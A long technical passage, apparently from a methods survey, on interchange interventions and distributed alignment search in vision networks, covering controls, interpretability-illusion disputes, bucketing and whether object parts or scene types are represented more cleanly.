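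The control is to swap random sites of the same size. For a wheel that covers nine patch tokens, the experimenter swaps nine tokens elsewhere many times and compares the wheel's score with the full range of scores from those swaps. For learned directions, random directions are a weak control because swapping ten of them hardly ever changes a label. A fairer control runs the same search, with the same $k$ and training pairs, on tokens that should not carry information about the wheel. If that information has spread to those tokens, the control will score too high and make the wheel's own site look worse than it is.

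### How flexible the alignment is

DAS only rotates the state. A more flexible method could bend it with any reversible function $\varphi$, swap $k$ coordinates of the result and transform it back:

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big((I-P_k)\,\varphi(h_b) + P_k\,\varphi(h_s)\big).$$

With $\varphi(h) = Rh$, this is DAS. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\varphi$ can be any reversible function, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm and any network that meets five assumptions:

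- The possible inputs are countable, as digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
- Every layer has, for each possible output, some state that produces it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the order in which the algorithm computes its variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, this works because every image has its own state (the second assumption), so $\varphi$ can write the image's concept value in some coordinates and a code for the individual image in the others. A swap then combines the source's concept value with the base's code. If no image has this combination, $\varphi^{-1}$ is free to map it to a state that produces whatever output the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. The alignment works like a lookup table, so we learn nothing from it about how the network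 computes.

The theorem concerns whole layers, and a smaller site can violate its third assumption. After the last block of ViT-B/16, changing the patch tokens cannot change the label, so even an unlimited $\varphi$ would fail at that site.

Sutter and colleagues also tested what such maps can learn in practice. A small network received four vectors and had to decide whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. With rotations, the IIA for the intermediate comparisons was much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones. With a non-linear map it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the comparisons no longer appeared specific to the earlier layers. In a network with random weights, the most flexible map still reached more than 80% IIA. For a sentence-completion task, the maps reached 100% on language models with random weights. Swapping more coordinates also raised the score.

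Sites can therefore be compared only if the type of map and the number of swapped coordinates are the same. Restricting the map to rotations helps, but it relies on an assumption about how networks store concepts. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify their inclination towards it. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In the sentence task, the non-linear map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training. A test on new photographs should therefore include car models and kitchens absent from the alignment's training data, because new pairs made from the same objects are too similar to the training pairs.

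An untrained copy of the network is another useful control, but its score needs to be compared with 50%, not with 0 as for a trained network. If half of the predictions are "street", a network that always outputs "street" gets half of the informative pairs right.

### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Rotations can mislead as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network with one input $x$, three hidden units and one output:

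$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always 0. Only the third passes the input on. If the base has $x = 1$ and the source has $x = 5$, swapping along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which doesn't involve the third unit, changes the base's state from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for the source. The swap takes the difference between the inputs from a unit that has no effect on the output and transfers it to a unit that is normally 0. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

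Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The model completes a sentence in which one person gives something to another, and it has to name the recipient. To do so, it uses the order in which the two names first appear. The researchers swapped this order at two sites at the sentence's last token: the hidden units of one feed-forward layer, which earlier work had found to be unimportant for the task, and the running state after the same block. "Preference removed" in the table is the average percentage by which a swap reduces the model's preference for the right name. Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

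| State replaced | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward units | −8% | 0.0% |
| One learned direction in them | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole running state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One learned direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the activation along one direction in the feed-forward layer has a considerable effect, but replacing every unit has none, so the remaining directions must cancel the effect. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that so many layers would contain both a real variable and something that exactly cancels it, and they consider at least some of these directions illusions. The third row shows their check, which leaves out the part of the direction that later weights ignore. If most of the effect then disappears, they suspect an illusion.

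Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject both the "illusion" label and the check. They argue that the inputs naturally make the state vary in directions that later weights ignore, and that a method for studying distributed representations should be able to find this variation. They apply the check to the third unit of the small network, whose direction is $(0, 0, 1)$. Removing the ignored part changes the direction to $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a swap along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The check would therefore reject a unit that both sides accept as the right answer.

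This counterexample depends on leaving $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ at its reduced length. Swapping along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling it to that length makes the output 5 again. This contradicts Wu and colleagues, who write that rescaling would make the problem worse. The check still fails in this network because, with a single output, the part that matters always points along the output weights $(0, 2, 1)$. Every direction that has an effect therefore passes the rescaled check, including the misleading one. A feed-forward layer with 768 outputs leaves more room for the check to distinguish directions.

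Wu and colleagues also object to what Makelov and colleagues count as success. They consider an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 4% a failure, since the model itself solves 91.6% of the sentences. They also point out that the preference measure can reach 50% when a probability merely moves from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so one that regularly removes half of the preference matters even if it never changes an answer alone. In a factual recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned a direction from a single pair of facts, but Wu and colleagues say such a direction overfits and only copies the source's answer.

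When comparing sites, the most useful control is to swap the whole site that contains the learned direction. In the small network, replacing both of the first two units gives $(5, 0, 1)$ and leaves the output at 1, while swapping only the learned direction within them changes it to 5. This shows that the site doesn't normally pass on such a difference, though it doesn't settle what to call the direction.

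This problem can arise in vision networks because many directions in their activations have no effect on later layers. The feed-forward layers of ViT-B/16 have 3,072 hidden units and 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 hidden directions don't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues consider the running state between blocks safer for subspace swaps. In ResNet-50's last map, pooling also discards 98,304 directions and keeps only 2,048 averages.

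Swapping cells can have a similar effect. If the wheel is in different places in the base and source images, swapping only the cells over the base's wheel removes the wheel. Position then seems to matter, even if swapping the whole map changes nothing.

### Copies elsewhere

A low score can also be misleading. Wu and colleagues searched the attention heads of the same GPT-2 block for the order of the names. Each head alone scored an IIA of 0%, and the two most important heads together scored less than 20%. The block's whole attention output scored 48%, and the running state after it scored 69%. Anyone who tested only single heads would have concluded that the block doesn't carry the order of the names.

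Makelov and colleagues mention a related problem from earlier work on language models, in which normally inactive components take over when another component is disturbed. A site may therefore perform the computation in ordinary runs and still score badly when swapped.

The experimenter can check for copies of the site's information elsewhere in the layer by swapping everything in the layer except the site. On minimal pairs, this swap and a swap of the site alone together distinguish four cases.

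| Where the wheel is | Removing a wheel: site only / all but the site | Adding a wheel: site only / all but the site |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the site | Works / fails | Works / fails |
| Only elsewhere | Fails / works | Fails / works |
| A full copy in each, either one enough | Fails / fails | Works / works |
| Half in each, both needed | Works / works | Fails / fails |

The last two cases look identical if the experimenter averages over pairs that add a wheel and pairs that remove one, because both swaps then score 50%.

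### Other concepts carried along

Crossed pairs show whether a swap transfers the building front along with the wheel, but a single score can hide how often this happens. RAVEL, a benchmark for language models, uses two scores instead. The cause score measures how often the swap transfers the intended attribute, and the isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay the same. A swap with no effect scores 0% on cause and 100% on isolation, while replacing the whole layer scores 100% and 0%, so both average 50% even though neither is useful. The experimenter should therefore report the two scores separately, along with the share of pairs on which the swap transfers the intended attribute and leaves the others unchanged.

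In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a version of DAS on RAVEL that tries to change a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B without changing its country, continent or time zone. Its IIA on held-out examples was only 14.3%. They conclude that the method isolated "language" partly by discarding most of what distinguishes one language from another. The analogous result for a kitchen would be a direction that leaves everything else in the room unchanged but hardly changes the scene type.

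### States that no image produces

After a swap, the network continues from a state that usually doesn't correspond to any photograph. If an experimenter pastes a 3 × 3 block of cells from another image into ResNet-50's 14 × 14 map, the next 3 × 3 filter covers at least one pasted cell at 25 positions. At 24 of them it also covers original cells, so it combines the states of two images. After the last map, the network averages over positions instead of applying another filter, so the block's borders no longer matter, though the averages may still be unusual. In a transformer, every token can attend to the pasted tokens in the next block, so the mixing isn't confined to a border.

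A swap isn't invalid just because it produces a state that no input could. In the network with three hidden units, inputs can only produce states of the form $(x, 0, x)$, but swapping the third unit, the correct site, produces $(1, 0, 5)$. If experimenters rejected every such state, they could swap only whole layers.

Researchers can measure the damage done by pasting if they replace a wheel with one from another photograph, a swap for which the concept-level model predicts no change. If the label changes on 12% of these pairs, pasting probably also causes some of the failures in the main test. The same control can detect damage that looks like success, such as when a broken wheel makes the network output "not street".

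### Measures that accept random explanations

Many studies of vision networks delete concepts instead of swapping them. Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026) that deletion gives unreliable measures of faithfulness. Setting a concept to zero doesn't guarantee that it is gone or that other concepts are unaffected. The result may also be far from anything the network normally computes, in which case its output is poor evidence of how it processes ordinary images.

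Kumar and Ahuja examine an alternative: predicting the network's output from the explanation and comparing the prediction with the actual output. The explanations consist of directions for each class, found without labels, and a number for how important each direction is. Kumar and Ahuja tested whether three such measures can detect a bad explanation, using a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on photographs of about a hundred object categories. They used the last layer's own weights as a perfect explanation of that layer, then replaced the importances with random numbers, and after that the directions too.

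| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SHAP's measure, label kept | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE's measure, label kept | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| Kumar and Ahuja's measure, label kept | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| Kumar and Ahuja's measure, probability error | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

C-SHAP's measure trains a small network to rebuild the state from the concepts, and it gave random concepts a far higher score than the perfect ones. ICE's measure also rebuilds the state but doesn't use the importances, so wrong importances don't affect its score. The new measure adds up the concepts, weighted by importance. It has the same form as the network's last layer, so its perfect score in the first column is guaranteed.

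The third and fourth rows matter most for interchange interventions. With random importances, the predicted label was still right 97.5% of the time, although the probabilities were almost entirely wrong. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the network's probabilities and those predicted by the explanation. If the network assigns 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to three labels and the explanation gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the label is right but the error is 0.5. Among seven existing methods tested on this ResNet-50, ICE kept the label in 98.9% of cases but had an error of 0.63. The best method, a sparse autoencoder, had an error of 0.20.

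IIA also counts only labels, so it would help to report how far a swap moves the probabilities, as long as a change that leaves the label the same doesn't count as a successful swap. Kumar and Ahuja's measure applies only to the last layer and doesn't test swaps, but their procedure is easy to borrow. If an experimenter replaces the learned directions with random ones, or exchanges the sites for "wheel" and "building front", the score should fall.

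### What an average hides

An IIA of 78% might mean that the swap fails at random on about a fifth of the pairs, or that it always works for some images and not for others. Li, Tan and colleagues developed a method called *bucketing* to distinguish these cases. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly and swap the site between every pair, in both directions. They connect two inputs if the swaps in both directions give the predicted output. They then search for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of the possible connections exist, starting from the best-connected inputs and adding others one at a time. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

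One of their tests used a GPT-2 model trained to evaluate

$$y = (p \wedge q) \vee r.$$

DAS reached an IIA of about 0.78 when the final answer $y$ was deliberately aligned with an early site. Bucketing split the inputs by whether $p \wedge q$ was true. When $p \wedge q$ is false, $y$ equals $r$, so a site that contains only $r$ seems to contain the answer.

We can check that this explains the score. With $a = p \wedge q$, a swap at a site that contains only $r$ produces $a_b \vee r_s$, while the hypothesis predicts $a_s \vee r_s$. The two agree whenever $r_s$ is true, which is half the time. When it is false, they agree if $a_b = a_s$, with probability $(3/4)^2 + (1/4)^2 = 5/8$. The expected IIA is

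$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac58 = 0.81,$$

close to the measured 0.78. A site that carries only "there is a road sign" could in the same way pass for one that carries "street".

In a second test, Gemma-2-2B had to retrieve an item from a list of ten groups. The hypothesis was that the model looks up the group by its position. Only 24% of the possible connections existed, but the swaps worked well for the first three groups and the last. A classifier based on the model's internal features selected inputs on which the IIA was 98%.

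However, a high score within a bucket can be uninformative if the variable being swapped has nearly the same value throughout the bucket. For the cities in RAVEL, one bucket contained mostly English-speaking cities and another mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a swap with no effect would score 100%. The same applies to the bucket in the logic task where $p \wedge q$ is true, because the answer there is always "true". In vision, a high score on a bucket of street photographs is evidence for a wheel variable only if some of the photographs lack a wheel.

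An experimenter can also use different concept-level models for different images. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) assign each input to one of several causal models, or to a trivial one that makes no claim about what happens inside the network. They call the share of inputs with a non-trivial model the hypothesis's strength. Increasing this share usually lowers the IIA, so they set a minimum IIA and assign as many inputs as they can to non-trivial models.

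In a test on a GPT-2 model that evaluates logical expressions with 64 possible inputs, each single causal model covered at most half of the inputs when the required interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 100%. One combination of causal models covered 75% and another 88%. When the required IIA was lowered to 80%, every causal model covered all the inputs, so coverage no longer distinguished between them.

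For streets, one model might use wheels in photographs where a car is close to the camera, and another might use building fronts in some of the others, leaving the rest unexplained. The experimenter would have to fix the rule for assigning photographs before testing it on new ones. Otherwise, they could raise the score just by leaving out the photographs on which the swap failed. Pîslar and colleagues used every possible input of their tasks, so they had no new ones on which to test the assignment. Neither their method nor bucketing seems to have been tried on vision networks yet.

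### What to report

To make scores from different sites comparable, a report would include:

- the layer, positions, channels or directions of the site, and how many values the swap replaces;
- the type of alignment, its number of free parameters, and how many pairs it was fitted to;
- the scores on new, crossed pairs, separately for informative and uninformative pairs and for adding and removing the concept, with standard errors that allow for the same photograph appearing in several pairs;
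- the score of the same procedure at other sites of equal size and on an untrained network;
- for learned directions, the score for swapping the whole site they lie in;
- the score for swapping everything except the site;
- how often other concepts change, and how often replacing a wheel with another wheel changes the label;
- which kinds of photograph the swap works for, and what share of the total they make up.

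The made-up scores in the following table show how some of these controls could change the ranking of four sites for "wheel" in ViT-B/16. The imaginary network has one output for whether there is a wheel and another for whether there is a building front, and a swap succeeds only if both outputs are as predicted. All pairs differ in the wheel, and half of the new pairs also differ in the building front. The control is the same procedure at other patch tokens in the same layer, with the same number of tokens and directions. The corrected score is $(S - C)/(1 - C)$, where $S$ is the score on new pairs and $C$ is the control score.

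| Invented example: site | Minimal pairs used for fitting | New pairs | Control | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel's 9 patch tokens after block 4, non-linear map | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Whole class token after block 11 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Wheel's 9 patch tokens after block 4, all directions | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| The same 9 tokens, 10 learned directions in each | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

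The ranking in the last column is the exact reverse of the ranking in the first. The class token loses its high score on the new pairs because patching it also copies the building front. The non-linear map still has the best score on new pairs, and only the control shows that it scores nearly as well on tokens away from the wheel. The ten learned directions have the lowest score in the first column, but their score drops the least.

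## Whether object parts give cleaner results than scene types

The hypothesis that object parts such as wheels allow cleaner swaps than scene types such as kitchens combines three claims. Parts might occupy fewer image positions, they might occupy fewer channels or directions, and concept-level models built on parts might predict interventions better. Any of these can hold without the others. In the four-cell network, for instance, "field" occupies every position but only one channel.

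As of October 2026, no published study appears to have used interchange interventions to compare an object part with a scene type in the same network. The evidence comes from experiments with other aims, most of which edited images or read information out of a network.

### Whether parts occupy fewer positions

A wheel's pixels lie in a small region, but a network could infer the wheel from the road beneath it. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) looked for such inference in concept bottleneck models. These models predict a list of human concepts from the image, then predict the label from those concepts alone. The researchers define each concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that determines it. A predictor that uses only this region should ignore changes elsewhere in the image.

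In their synthetic images, each object is a square or a triangle, and its shape gives no information about the shapes of the others. They also used CUB, which has bird photographs with 112 attributes such as wing colour, and COCO photographs with ten kinds of object. In one test, they blacked out either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept. The table gives the average change in the concept's predicted probability for a standard model.

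| Images | Own region hidden | Unrelated region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| COCO | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CUB | 0.113 | 0.107 |

The synthetic score of 0.500 is what a perfectly local predictor would get. With the object hidden, such a predictor can only output a fixed probability $p$ for "square". If it was right before the object was hidden, this probability changes by $1-p$ for squares and $p$ for triangles, and the average change is $\tfrac12(1-p) + \tfrac12 p = \tfrac12$ for any $p$.

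In the bird images, hiding the tail affects the predicted tail colour barely more than hiding an unrelated part does. Raman and colleagues conclude that the model infers the tail's colour from the body or head. The similarity of the two scores is better evidence for this than their small size, because even a perfectly local predictor could have a small score. The 112 attributes form 28 groups, so if a bird has one attribute per group, only a quarter of them are present. A local predictor that answers "absent" for every hidden part would then change by only 0.25.

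Another test searched for the most damaging pattern that could be added outside the local region. On the synthetic images, this pattern completely reversed the standard model's predictions (an average change of 1.000), although hiding the other, unrelated object had little effect. Deeper networks were more vulnerable, even with the same number of parameters or the same receptive field. But the search allowed patterns of any strength, so a high score doesn't mean that the network uses distant context in ordinary images. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector, had a lower score of 0.724, but hiding that object changed their predictions by 0.355, so which model is more local depends on the measure.

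The training labels may explain part of the result on birds. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compares labels shared by a whole species with labels for each photograph. With species-level labels, the most active patches often lay on the head, even for concepts unrelated to it. This makes sense because a network that recognises a species by its head can infer every species-level attribute. Labels for each photograph gave a better match between activations and parts. Raman and colleagues took their 112 attributes from the work associated with species-level labels. The audit illustrates only a few concepts, but it suggests that where a network represents an object part, such as a wheel, depends on how the network learned about that part.

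Raman and colleagues left out global concepts such as "kitchen". The local region for a kitchen is the whole image, so no pixels lie outside it and every predictor would pass their locality test. Their results weaken the claim that parts are local, but can't show whether scene types are any less local.

### Local and diffuse shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training images but is irrelevant to the task. The ICML 2026 workshop paper *Representation Is Not Reliance* uses automated concept discovery to find shortcuts in a network trained on biased images, then follows them from layer to layer. Localized cues remained traceable through most layers and weakened only in the final stage, where the network pools over positions. Interventions that weakened these cues also changed how much the network relied on them.

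Wang and Lu found that image regions usually stop controlling the output well before the final stage. The two results are compatible, because a pattern can remain visible in its original place after the network has copied its information elsewhere. The workshop paper also reports that the same patterns were separable and spatially coherent in a network trained without the bias, so finding a cue in one place doesn't show that the network uses it.

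Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution*, tried to separate localized shortcuts from diffuse ones without swapping internal states. Their method, OSCAR, compares three networks. In the test on photographs of faces, the first network is biased. It learns to predict hair colour from 5,000 images of blond people, all but 25 of them women, and 5,000 images of people who aren't blond, all but 25 of them men. The second learns to predict hair colour from more balanced data, and the third learns to predict gender. An attribution method scores the importance of each image region, and the researchers take each region's median rank over all test images. They infer a shortcut if the biased network's ranking resembles the gender network's more than the balanced network's ranking can explain.

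This similarity, measured as a partial correlation, was 0.96 for faces and 0.91 for chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was the patient's sex. As the researchers added images that broke the association, the correlation became negative for faces and fell towards zero for X-rays. They take this as a sign that the cues were localized in faces and diffuse in X-rays. If so, the same attribute can be local in one dataset and diffuse in another.

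Achara and colleagues are unsure whether "diffuse" is the right word. The fluid has no fixed position, which also affects the rankings. With another network design, the X-ray correlation became slightly negative and the cues appeared more localized in the maps.

They also reweighted the cells of the last feature map, giving lower weights to regions associated with the shortcut. For a ResNet-50 on faces, accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. Moving the weights to random places gave an average of 21.1%. On X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%. This supports the idea that a local cue is easier to control by position, though they rescaled states rather than replacing them with states from another image. The method also uses the same weights for every image, so it suits cropped faces better than street photographs,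 where wheels appear in different places.

### Positions within one image

The varying position of wheels can also mislead studies of individual tokens. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to extract 32,000 concepts from the tokens of DINOv2. They measured how local each concept is by the entropy of its activation over token positions, pooled across 1.4 million images. Suppose a wheel concept is equally active in 16 of the 256 patch tokens in each image, and wheels appear equally often at every position. Its pooled entropy is $\ln 256$, the same as for a concept equally active in every token of every image. Within a single image, the entropy is $\ln 16$ for the wheel concept and still $\ln 256$ for the other. An experimenter choosing a mask needs the within-image entropy, because it measures how widely the concept is spread in that image.

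Some of their findings don't depend on this measure. For several object classes, one of the three most important concepts was active almost everywhere except on the object, and it disappeared when they masked the object. So replacing only a rabbit's tokens could leave evidence for the rabbit in the base image in the surrounding tokens.

Fel and colleagues also found hundreds of concepts that were active only in registers and matched properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style. The network has four registers, so each of these concepts occupies at most four positions, while a wheel 48 pixels wide touches at least 16 patches. A concept that describes the whole image therefore needn't occupy more positions than a part does. However, lighting isn't a scene type, and the researchers didn't swap these concepts between images.

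### Object detectors in scene networks

Researchers began studying objects inside scene classifiers before transformers were introduced. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) examined a network with the AlexNet design, trained without object labels on 2.4 million photographs from 205 scene categories. They showed online workers the 60 image regions that most activated each channel and asked them to name the common theme.

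Many of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer responded to objects. Fifteen detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, with each channel detecting a particular type. The number of channels that detected an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it occurred (0.54). This suggests that the network learned to detect objects because they helped it classify scenes.

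The researchers also simplified photographs by removing annotated objects one at a time, each time choosing the object whose removal least lowered the correct scene's score. They stopped when the network no longer recognised the scene. The bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. In bookstores, the bookcase remained in 96%. Much of this network's evidence for "bedroom" is therefore in the region of the bed, even though "bedroom" describes the whole image.

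The network's channels also responded to smaller areas than its design allows. The researchers slid small occluding squares over photographs and estimated that a channel in the last convolutional stage typically responded to an area 72 pixels wide, compared with a theoretical receptive field of 195 pixels. Deep layers of a convolutional network can thus represent parts at fairly local positions, but they can also do this for the objects that identify a scene.

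Workers didn't identify an object for 115 of the 256 channels, and Zhou and colleagues say the network might use textures or parts as well as objects. The later removal experiments showed that object channels affect scene labels, but they didn't establish whether the network also computes a separate variable for the scene type.

### Scene type as a variable or a summary

A network could detect cupboards, a hob and a sink and combine the evidence only when it outputs "kitchen", or it could compute a scene variable earlier and use it in later layers. If any two of the three objects make a kitchen, these possibilities predict different results for some swaps.

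| Objects in base | Objects in source | After swapping a scene variable | After swapping only the hob | After swapping all three objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboards | Hob | Not a kitchen | Kitchen | Not a kitchen |
| Cupboards, hob | Cupboards, sink | Kitchen | Not a kitchen | Kitchen |
| Cupboards, hob, sink | Cupboards | Not a kitchen | Kitchen | Not a kitchen |

In the second row, both photographs show kitchens, so swapping a scene variable should change nothing. Swapping only the hob leaves just the cupboards, so the label should change.

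The scene variable and the full set of objects always give the same label, so telling them apart requires another output, such as whether the room has a sink. In the last row, swapping a scene variable should leave the sink in the output, while swapping all three objects should remove it. If no small site before the output passes this test, the scene type is probably only a summary of the objects. A scene variable at the network's last step is again weak evidence, because the output weights already define one.

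*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. It uses interchange interventions on models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The causal model separates the scene layout, the requested object and the target's location, which follows from the other two. Suppose the original input shows an apple on the left and a cup on the right, and the instruction asks for the apple. In the source input, the objects have changed places and the instruction asks for the cup, so the target is still on the left. Copying either the layout or the requested object from the source should make the robot reach right, but copying the target's location should change nothing.

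All three variables can be distinguished by adding two more kinds of source, one that changes only the request and one that changes only the layout. A scene type would be like the target's location if a network computes it from objects. But the robot study concerns layouts and object identities, so it doesn't show whether object parts such as wheels give cleaner results than scene types such as kitchens.

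### Whether parts need fewer directions

The evidence from convolutional networks doesn't support the idea that object parts give cleaner results than scene types. In the removal studies, some scene types depended on about 20 of 512 channels, and Fong and Vedaldi could detect scenes well with fewer filters than most other categories needed. But those filters may also encode other concepts. When Fong and Vedaldi compared the channel weights they had learned for different concepts, "bedroom" had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with "headboard" and 0.85 with "bed", and "street" had a similarity of 0.73 with "license plate".

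With weight vectors of length 1, a swap that raises the "bedroom" coordinate by 1 also raises the "headboard" coordinate by 0.90. A swap that raises "wheel" by 1 raises its closest concept, "headlight", by 0.66. Based on these few examples, a part may be easier to isolate than a scene type. However, nearly every photograph with a headboard shows a bedroom, so a classifier trained to detect headboards may have learned to detect bedrooms. Training the classifiers on more varied photographs could make the "bedroom" and "headboard" vectors less similar without any change to the network.

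Parts can be harder to isolate once a network has combined the image into one vector. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports attempts to remove or insert one object in a scene's embedding. Performance dropped substantially when two objects shared concepts, such as a colour. Smaller edits often worked better in these cases, which fits the paper's suggestion that the objects' contributions overlap. The wheels of two cars share nearly everything except their position, so swapping only the left car's wheel may fail at the class token even if the same swap works at its patch tokens. Scene types don't have this problem because an image usually has only one.

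### Whether part-based models predict better

A clean site doesn't guarantee good predictions. The networks that Khanzadeh and colleagues audited had a separate built-in site for each digit, but the intended concept model still mispredicted the effects of many edits because the networks had learned to use ink colour. The researchers also prove that, whatever concept model an auditor chooses from images and labels alone, some network fits all the observations but contradicts that model on at least 36% of the edits they considered.

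A kitchen model can also fail because its rule is wrong. Suppose the network requires a hob and at least one of the other two objects, while the concept-level model accepts any two of the three. They disagree only about rooms with cupboards and a sink but no hob. Assume each object appears independently in half of the images, and the experimenter swaps the hob's site perfectly. The concept-level model's prediction then fails when the base image has both other objects and the source image has no hob. This happens in one pair in eight, so the IIA is 0.875.

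All these failures are on uninformative pairs. The concept-level model predicts a change only if the base has exactly one of the other two objects, and in those cases the two rules agree. The IIA is therefore 1.00 on informative pairs and 0.83 on the rest. A wheel model that predicts only whether a wheel is visible has no such rule that could be wrong. Comparing overall scores would therefore make the kitchen look less cleanly represented than the wheel, although the swap worked perfectly in both cases.

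### A matched comparison

A direct test needs images in which the part and the scene type vary independently. An experimenter could render kitchens and bedrooms that each contain a trolley, either on wheels or on plain legs, giving four combinations. The network would be trained to predict both the room type and whether the trolley has wheels. Both concepts would then be outputs, so neither would have an advantage near the end of the network. The experimenter should also check that the network predicts both equally accurately.

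Ordinary ResNets have no class token, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe a hybrid that turns a convolutional feature map into patch tokens. With a 14 × 14 map, this network would have all four kinds of site: channels, image positions, 196 patch tokens and the class token. But the channels and image positions in the convolutional layers would always come before the tokens, so differences between them could reflect depth. Running the same test on a plain ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 would help separate the effect of depth from that of the kind of site.

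Area is harder to match, because the evidence for "kitchen" in a rendered room can cover all 196 patches, while a wheel 48 pixels wide touches 9 to 16. A second set of images could place two pictures of 96 × 96 pixels side by side on a grey background. One would show a kitchen or a bedroom, and the other would show the foot of a trolley, with or without a wheel, enlarged to fill its picture. If both pictures line up with the patch grid, each covers 36 tokens or cells. The network would need training on these collages too, because they don't look like ordinary photographs.

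At each site, the experimenter would learn separate alignments for the wheel and the kitchen, using the same number of training pairs and the same number of directions, perhaps 1, 10 and 100. Ten directions per token replace 360 values across 36 patch tokens but only 10 in the class token, so it would help to test 360 directions in the class token too. For whole channels or cells, the number of replaced values should match as closely as the network allows. The experimenter would repeat the swaps after several blocks, testing both concepts each time, and use new rooms and trolleys for the final scores.

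Suppose the collages gave the following scores with equal numbers of replaced values.

| Invented scores | Patch tokens | Class token |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Kitchen | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The wheel scores 0.30 higher than the scene type at the patch tokens and 0.20 lower at the class token. Its average advantage across the two sites is only 0.05, but the advantage differs by 0.50 between them. An experimenter who tested only patch tokens would greatly overestimate the general advantage of parts. With 1,000 independent pairs for each score, the standard error of the average advantage would be at most 0.016. Pairs from the same room aren't independent, so the experimenter would need many different rooms to reach this precision.

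Comparing the collages with the full rooms would then show how much area matters. If the wheel leads at the patch tokens in the full rooms but not in the collages, its smaller area probably explains the lead. If the wheel still leads when both concepts cover 36 tokens, and the control swaps score equally low for both, the network probably represents the wheel more cleanly at that site.
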